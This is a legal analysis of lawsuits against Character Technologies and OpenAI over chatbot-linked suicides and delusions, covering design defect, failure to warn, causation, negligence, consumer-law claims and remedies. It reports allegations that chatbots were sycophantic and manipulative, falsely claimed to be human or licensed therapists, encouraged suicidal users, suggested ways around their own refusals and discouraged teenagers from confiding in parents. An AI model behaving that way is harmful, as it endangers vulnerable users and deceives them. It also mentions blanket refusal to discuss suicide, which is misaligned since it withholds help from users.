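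In California the maker must justify its design once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury. That rule comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, in which a man was hurt while operating a loader on sloping ground. The court reasoned that most of the evidence about a design's risks, costs and alternatives is technical and held by the maker. If jurors find the evidence evenly balanced on whether the benefits of GPT-4o's warmth outweighed its dangers, OpenAI loses on that issue in California but would win in a state that leaves the burden with the plaintiff.

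TJLP's California clients have another advantage. Federal courts, including the one that heard *Garcia*, generally do not let lawyers use later safety improvements to prove a defect, although lawyers may use them to show that a change was feasible if the maker disputes it. California has a similar ban, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the ban does not apply to strict liability. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a new version of GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm, as judged by clinicians. TJLP's amended *Irwin* complaint (2025) calls GPT-4o itself the defective product, and the newer model is an obvious candidate for the safer design.

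### The missing warnings

Garcia argues that Character Technologies should have warned children and their parents that the app could lead to addiction, manipulation and mental harm. The warning could have been as simple as a prominent recommendation that users be over 18. TJLP's 2026 complaints against OpenAI, *Lines v. OpenAI* and *Carrier v. OpenAI*, each plead failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence.

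The plaintiffs must also show that these risks were known or knowable, and Garcia's evidence on this is quite good. Shazeer and De Freitas co-wrote a Google paper which noted that people extend social expectations to chatbots "even when explicitly aware that they are not human". Fortune reported in November 2025 that the plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that the model was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

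But evidence that a risk was known can also hurt the plaintiff. Garcia alleges that the dangers "were unknown to everyone but Defendants", yet relies on public statements by experts and regulators to prove that the defendants knew. The company could argue that parents were also able to read those statements. Garcia could reply that few parents read regulators' advisories, and that she had never heard of language models when her son began using one.

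In their motion to dismiss, the defendants argued that the failure-to-warn claim failed because Garcia had not alleged a practice of monitoring Sewell's access to technology, using parental controls or reading the warnings that come with software. Judge Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings. She found it sufficient that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of its dangers. The judge added that a plaintiff who fails to read a warning, or who already understands the risk, cannot blame a failure to warn for the injury. Garcia would therefore have faced these questions again at trial.

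Many users know that they are talking to a machine. Kevin Roose reported in *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (New York Times, 2024) that Sewell knew the character was not a real person, although Garcia alleges that he lacked the maturity to understand this. The sentence in the Google paper helps Garcia because it suggests that people can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is. It also means that a label reading "this is an AI" would have done little good. A useful warning would have to describe something users do not know, such as the tendency of ChatGPT's safeguards to weaken in long conversations, which OpenAI disclosed on the day the Raines sued. When OpenAI first knew of this tendency is likely to be an important question in the California cases.

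A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. A parent who sees a warning can take away a child's phone, but a delusional adult may dismiss it or ask the chatbot whether to believe it. Changing the design would probably help such users more. In the Florida State University case, where the victim was not the user, OpenAI has argued that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360.

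### Whether the design caused the harm

Causation is likely to be the hardest element for TJLP to prove. Garcia relies on the speed of Sewell's decline after he began using the app, his therapist's belief that some kind of addiction was involved, and his last conversation with a character just before he died. But such a decline may have other causes, and people may turn to chatbots because they are already distressed. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died whatever ChatGPT told them.

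Experiments can help show that a feature can cause harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that randomly assigned 1,604 people to sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies about personal conflicts. In one experiment, participants discussed a real dispute of their own with the model. Sycophantic replies raised their ratings of how right they had been by 25% and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 10%. In the other, participants imagined themselves in a written scenario, and the effects were 62% and 28%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

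These results support one step in TJLP's argument, since a single conversation made people surer of themselves. But the researchers did not measure delusions or self-harm, and a stated willingness to return falls far short of dependence.

The evidence on human-like features is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, reports a four-week trial with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. Neither the text or voice format nor the kind of conversation had a clear overall effect on loneliness or emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

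Even a large average effect would not establish what happened to a particular person. Suppose a feature multiplies the risk of some harm by R. Among users who suffer that harm, the share who would have escaped it without the feature is roughly (R − 1)/R, which exceeds one half only if R is greater than 2. Some courts therefore look for at least a doubling of risk when statistics are the main evidence that a product injured the plaintiff. Neither study provides such a figure for suicide or psychosis. Unlike most people injured by a drug or a chemical, TJLP's clients have a written record of almost every exposure.

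Both sides in *Raine* rely on that record. In its November 2025 court filing, OpenAI said that a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. That count and the count of 1,275 mentions of suicide could both be accurate, so a jury would have to decide whether the referrals or the mentions mattered more to him.

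Earlier illness does not by itself defeat a claim. Defendants must legally take their victims as they find them, and a plaintiff in California need only show that the defect was a substantial factor in the harm. But the plaintiff must separate the harm the product added from the harm that would have happened anyway. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes what appears to be the *Lines* case, in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened delusions he already had. A doctor who recorded his earlier episodes could compare them with this one, which would be better evidence than timing alone.

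Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant is not liable if the person understood the act and could have resisted it, but may be liable if the negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse. TJLP's clients can argue that suicide was foreseeable because OpenAI's safeguards were meant to prevent it. That is a strong argument on foreseeability, but it does not fully answer *Tate*, under which liability depends on the dead person's state of mind.

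OpenAI also blames misuse. In its answer in *Raine*, the company cited terms that forbid users from bypassing safeguards and require those under 18 to have a parent's consent. The Raines allege that ChatGPT itself suggested a way around its refusals. Even without that allegation, a company that offers a chatbot to the public can foresee that teenagers will ignore its terms and that some users will rephrase a refused request. In strict liability cases, California juries can reduce an award to reflect the user's share of the fault, so a finding that Adam misused ChatGPT would not necessarily end his parents' claim.

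### The Habib case

*Habib* is a harder test of TJLP's account of causation, because most of the alleged harm came through talk about philosophy. Mathias Habib was a 15-year-old in Lebanon who had used ChatGPT since 2023, at first for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. In its October 2026 announcement, TJLP says that he was healthy and had no history of mental illness, and that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. It alleges that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom.

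The San Francisco Focal gives a fuller version of the allegations. After Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, ChatGPT allegedly began acting as a mentor and introducing existential ideas of its own. His father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions. In late March 2026, Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts and asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. The family alleges that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers. They also allege that on 22 April it helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

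Because Mathias had no earlier illness, OpenAI can't use the explanation it has offered in *Raine*. His lack of earlier illness also makes the early conversations harder to fault, because nothing in them seems to have shown that he was at risk. A teacher might well have answered his remark about Marcus Aurelius with more Stoicism, and a library could have lent him Seneca. "Unprompted" may be fair if ChatGPT turned a passing mention into months of gloomy instruction, but the jury would need to read the exchanges to decide. A rule that ChatGPT must not discuss death and suffering with a 15-year-old would also keep him from much of the philosophy that schools teach.

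The allegations from late March onwards are different because ChatGPT, unlike a book, could reply to a user who asked whether he should kill himself. If it answered as the family alleges, they can propose a specific safer design, in which ChatGPT would stop playing the philosophical role and bring in a parent or a crisis service when a minor asked such a question. They could then argue, without needing a jury to find Stoicism dangerous, that nearly four weeks remained in which someone might have helped the boy.

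TJLP says the coordinated cases concern GPT-4o, but OpenAI withdrew that model from ChatGPT in February 2026, so Mathias's last conversations probably involved a newer one. The evidence about GPT-4o's sycophancy and hurried testing may not apply to the newer model. OpenAI had also introduced parental controls by then, which could support an argument that the family had a safer option. His father says nobody told them they needed one. He says the family thought their son was "totally safe", and that Mathias would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known there was a risk.

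## The claims paired with strict liability and the remedies sought

If Judge Schulman decided that ChatGPT is not a product, TJLP's clients would still have the negligence, unfair practices and other claims they plead on the same facts. American plaintiffs' lawyers routinely plead several claims, and a client who wins on two of them recovers only once for the same injury. The claims differ in what the plaintiff must prove and what a court can order.

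| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove, besides causation | Must the chatbot be a product? | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | A defective design or a missing warning | Yes | Damages |
| Negligence | A duty of care and a failure to meet it | No | Damages |
| Negligence per se | Breach of a statute meant to protect people like the victim | No | Damages |
| Florida's unfair practices statute | A deceptive or unfair practice and a financial loss | No | Damages for that loss, injunctions, legal fees |
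| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practice and lost money or property | No | Refunds and injunctions |
| Unjust enrichment | A benefit that the company cannot fairly keep | No | Return of the benefit |

### Negligence and the duty of care

Character Technologies argued that it had no special relationship with Sewell Setzer and therefore no duty to prevent his suicide. Florida law recognises such a duty when someone takes another person into custody, as a hospital does with a confined patient. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the company never had physical control of Sewell, but argued that its control of the app was enough. In her order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway found that the lawyers had cited no authority for that argument.

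She found a duty on another ground. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a man was hurt when his trenching machine struck a buried power cable. Florida's Supreme Court held that anyone whose activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" must lessen the risk or take precautions against it. A later Florida court added that the defendant must be in a position to control the risk. Judge Conway held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. She pointed to Garcia's many allegations that they had known of the dangers.

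Most companies that sell to the public would probably meet the low standard set in *McCain*. Garcia would still have had to prove carelessness and causation at trial.

California may be harder for TJLP on this point. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued a church whose pastors had counselled their suicidal son. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a professional, and OpenAI can argue that a general-purpose chatbot is even less like a therapist than a pastor is. TJLP's best reply is that its clients accuse OpenAI of making users' condition worse, as well as failing to rescue them. California courts generally require ordinary care from a defendant who helped create a danger, even without a special relationship. The allegation that ChatGPT encouraged a user is therefore stronger than the allegation that it should have called for help.

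### The March 2026 verdict against Instagram and YouTube

A social media case provides the best evidence that negligence can succeed without strict liability. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The Social Media Victims Law Center, TJLP's usual partner, represented her and calls hers the first American social media addiction case to reach a jury in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026).

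The jurors decided only negligence claims. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) shows they found that Meta had been negligent "in the design or operation of Instagram" and had negligently failed to warn of the danger. They did not consider strict liability because Judge Kuhl had dismissed those claims in 2023. According to the court's *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike* (2024), a fraudulent concealment claim against Meta survived the 2023 ruling.

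Ten of the 12 jurors consistently sided with K.G.M., one more than she needed. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and set punitive damages at $3 million, as reported in Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). The total award was $6 million. Judge Kuhl refused a new trial on 9 June, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Meta said it expected an appeal court to overturn her ruling.

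TJLP can cite the verdict as proof that jurors will hold a company responsible for careless design, but the judge's reasons for upholding it apply less well to chatbots. As Boies Schiller Flexner recounts, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. regardless of the content shown there. A jury can assess an endless feed without reading its posts, but it can identify sycophancy only by reading what ChatGPT wrote.

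Social media plaintiffs have since tried to revive strict liability in the same court. Daily Journal's *Social media plaintiff's counsel make 2nd try at strict liability claim* describes a hearing on whether a Florida minor, R.K.C., could bring the claims that Judge Kuhl had rejected. She does not appear to have published a ruling on that question. R.K.C. settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claims against Meta without payment days before jury selection, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny*.

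### Negligence per se

A plaintiff who pleads negligence per se relies on a statute to define what reasonable care required. Garcia relied on a Florida child exploitation law that makes it a crime to intentionally simulate sexual activity live over the internet for a viewer the offender knows, or should know, is under 16. The defendants replied that the characters' messages did not simulate sexual activity. Judge Conway found that both sides had offered only conclusory statements on this, and let the claim proceed. Her ruling therefore only weakly supports reading the statute to cover text from a chatbot.

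Some plaintiffs suing OpenAI rely on section 401(a) of California's Penal Code, which makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. The word "deliberately" is a problem for them, as "intentionally" was for Garcia. TJLP argued in the speech dispute that no human being intends a chatbot's output, so it would have to find the required intention elsewhere, perhaps in a decision to keep selling a model that staff knew was encouraging suicidal users. In a closely related case, Judge Kuhl dismissed the negligence per se claim in 2023 along with the strict liability claims.

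### Unfair and deceptive practices

Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) covers the sale of "any good or service", so a plaintiff can use it whether or not a chatbot is a product. The plaintiff must prove a deceptive act or unfair practice, causation and actual damages.

Garcia's allegations of deception resembled fraud, so federal rules required her to identify the false statements in detail. Judge Conway found that she had done so by describing the characters that claimed to be real people or mental health professionals.

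The defendants argued that Garcia had not alleged that any deception harmed Sewell. The judge disagreed about the characters' claims to be human, because Garcia had alleged that Sewell believed them. But the judge noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters were licensed. The false claim to be licensed was probably the clearest deception in the case, but it had the weakest stated connection to his death. The connection that the judge accepted was also open to challenge at trial, because Sewell reportedly knew he was talking to a machine.

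Judge Conway did not discuss damages separately. FDUTPA excludes claims for personal injury or death, and Florida courts usually measure a consumer's loss as the difference in value between what they paid for and what they got. Garcia might have recovered Sewell's subscription fees this way, but not compensation for losing her son. The claim was more useful to her for seeking an injunction and legal fees.

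California's Unfair Competition Law has a similar limit. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, which someone who used only the free version of ChatGPT may struggle to show. A judge can order refunds and injunctions but not damages. The law's advantage is that a plaintiff can base a claim on almost any other law the business broke, including section 401(a).

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 do not have to tie their case to one user's beliefs or losses in this way. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that, besides the charges about safety claims and sycophancy, Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding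 in their parents.

The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Some also want limits on self-improving models until OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values. That demand goes far beyond what a bereaved family could justify from its own case.

OpenAI responds that it has added parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the states' allegations may concern events before then. The timing matters more for injunctions than for penalties, because a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made. But Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

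The Florida Attorney General sued in June on ten counts, which include negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance as well as consumer-law claims. The state seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of FDUTPA. It refers to "the services of their ChatGPT product", which leaves open whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

### Google, the founders and the remaining claims

Character Technologies was a young company with large running costs, so Garcia had good reason to sue richer defendants. Judge Conway let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, but set a limit that partly addresses Eric Goldman's worry about suppliers. Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to what Google had made public. Garcia, however, alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app.

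She also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance with it. To show knowledge, she cited Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA, the chatbot model that Shazeer and De Freitas had developed there. Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. To show assistance, she cited the cloud computing and specialised chips that Google began supplying in May 2023.

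Judge Conway accepted both parts. She distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided the Islamic State by giving its members the same service as everyone else. Google, by contrast, had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. She was more generous to Garcia on knowledge, since a company can know that its own model is risky without knowing that another firm's app is defective. Google's $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character Technologies does little to show that Google knew the app was defective, because the companies announced the deal in August 2024, five months after Sewell died.

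The judge did not decide whether Shazeer and De Freitas were personally liable. They argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia replied that the company was their alter ego, meaning they controlled it so completely and misused it so badly that the court should treat its acts as theirs. The judge gave her 90 days to gather evidence on that point, after which the founders could renew their objection. The settlement left the question open. Florida's theory against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is more direct. The state alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o.

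Judge Conway dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact, and the judge found no conduct outrageous enough without it. Even if the conduct had been outrageous, the defendants had directed it at Sewell, and his mother was not present. Other parents suing under Florida law would face the same obstacle, since few watch their children's chats as they happen.

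Garcia's unjust enrichment claim survived. She argued that the defendants should not keep Sewell's subscription fees or his personal data, which they allegedly used to hold his attention and train their models. The defendants replied that he had received the app's features in return. Judge Conway would not find so early in the case that those features were adequate compensation for his data. She also let Garcia disown any contract that Sewell had made as a minor. The sums may be small, but the claim treats a child's conversations as valuable property, which could support an order to delete them.

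### Injunctions and the evidence for them

TJLP's clients seek changes to the products as well as money. In *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, the families asked the court to order Character.AI offline until the company fixed the product's alleged defects. The Raines want age verification, parental controls and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. The parents in *Shamblin* want OpenAI to alert a user's emergency contact when the user expresses suicidal thoughts.

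An alert to a relative could save a life, but some adults might stop confiding in ChatGPT if they knew it would send one. The number of alerts could also be very large, given OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent.

TJLP and researchers from Georgetown University and the University of Southern California set out a broader plan in *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that damages alone rarely change a company's conduct, because a profitable firm can absorb them. The team reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies, from tobacco settlements to orders agreed with the Federal Trade Commission, and tested their findings in interviews and at a meeting of lawyers, technologists and state officials.

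They recommend combining three kinds of measures. To prevent harm, courts would ban specific unsafe features, require safer default settings for minors and limit data collection. To reduce the harm that still occurs, companies would provide working parental controls and answer users' reports by fixed deadlines. To hold companies accountable, a senior compliance officer and an outside monitor would oversee their conduct. They advise against relying on staff training alone.

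One of their proposals, the universal holdout experiment, would help with the problem of causation. A company withholds new features from a randomly chosen group of users and compares that group with everyone else. If OpenAI had done this with memory or a warmer tone, both sides in the California cases would have better evidence about how those features affect people.

The evidence for the whole package of remedies is weaker. Four of the eight authors work for TJLP, which has an interest in ambitious remedies. The precedents come mostly from other industries, and where a settlement combined payments with new rules, it is hard to tell which changed the company's behaviour. Meta's August 2026 agreement to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram may provide a test.

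### Legislation and the fear of deterring useful products

Legislators could decide whether AI chatbots are products without waiting for the courts. TJLP has endorsed the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people and state attorneys general sue under federal law. It would also count mental anguish as harm, which would help plaintiffs who allege delusions but no physical injury. The Senate does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

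A New Jersey bill would classify chatbots as products under state law, but it does not appear to have passed. The bill could let plaintiffs bring strict liability claims, but it might also bar most of their negligence claims, because New Jersey's existing product liability statute replaces most negligence claims over products.

Critics of such bills fear that liability would drive useful products off the market. Lawsuits had a similar effect on childhood vaccines in the 1980s, when several makers stopped selling them in the United States and Congress created a no-fault compensation scheme to keep the rest. A chatbot company might respond to lawsuits by making its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, even with users the conversation would help.

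Supporters answer that the law penalises defects, not every injury, and that the risk-utility test requires a jury to weigh a design's benefits. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending product liability to social media, relies on Traynor's reasoning and stresses that liability gives makers a reason to design safer products. This argument is persuasive for features such as a character's false claim to be human, but less so for conversations with people in crisis, because users helped by a chatbot will rarely appear in court to describe the benefit.
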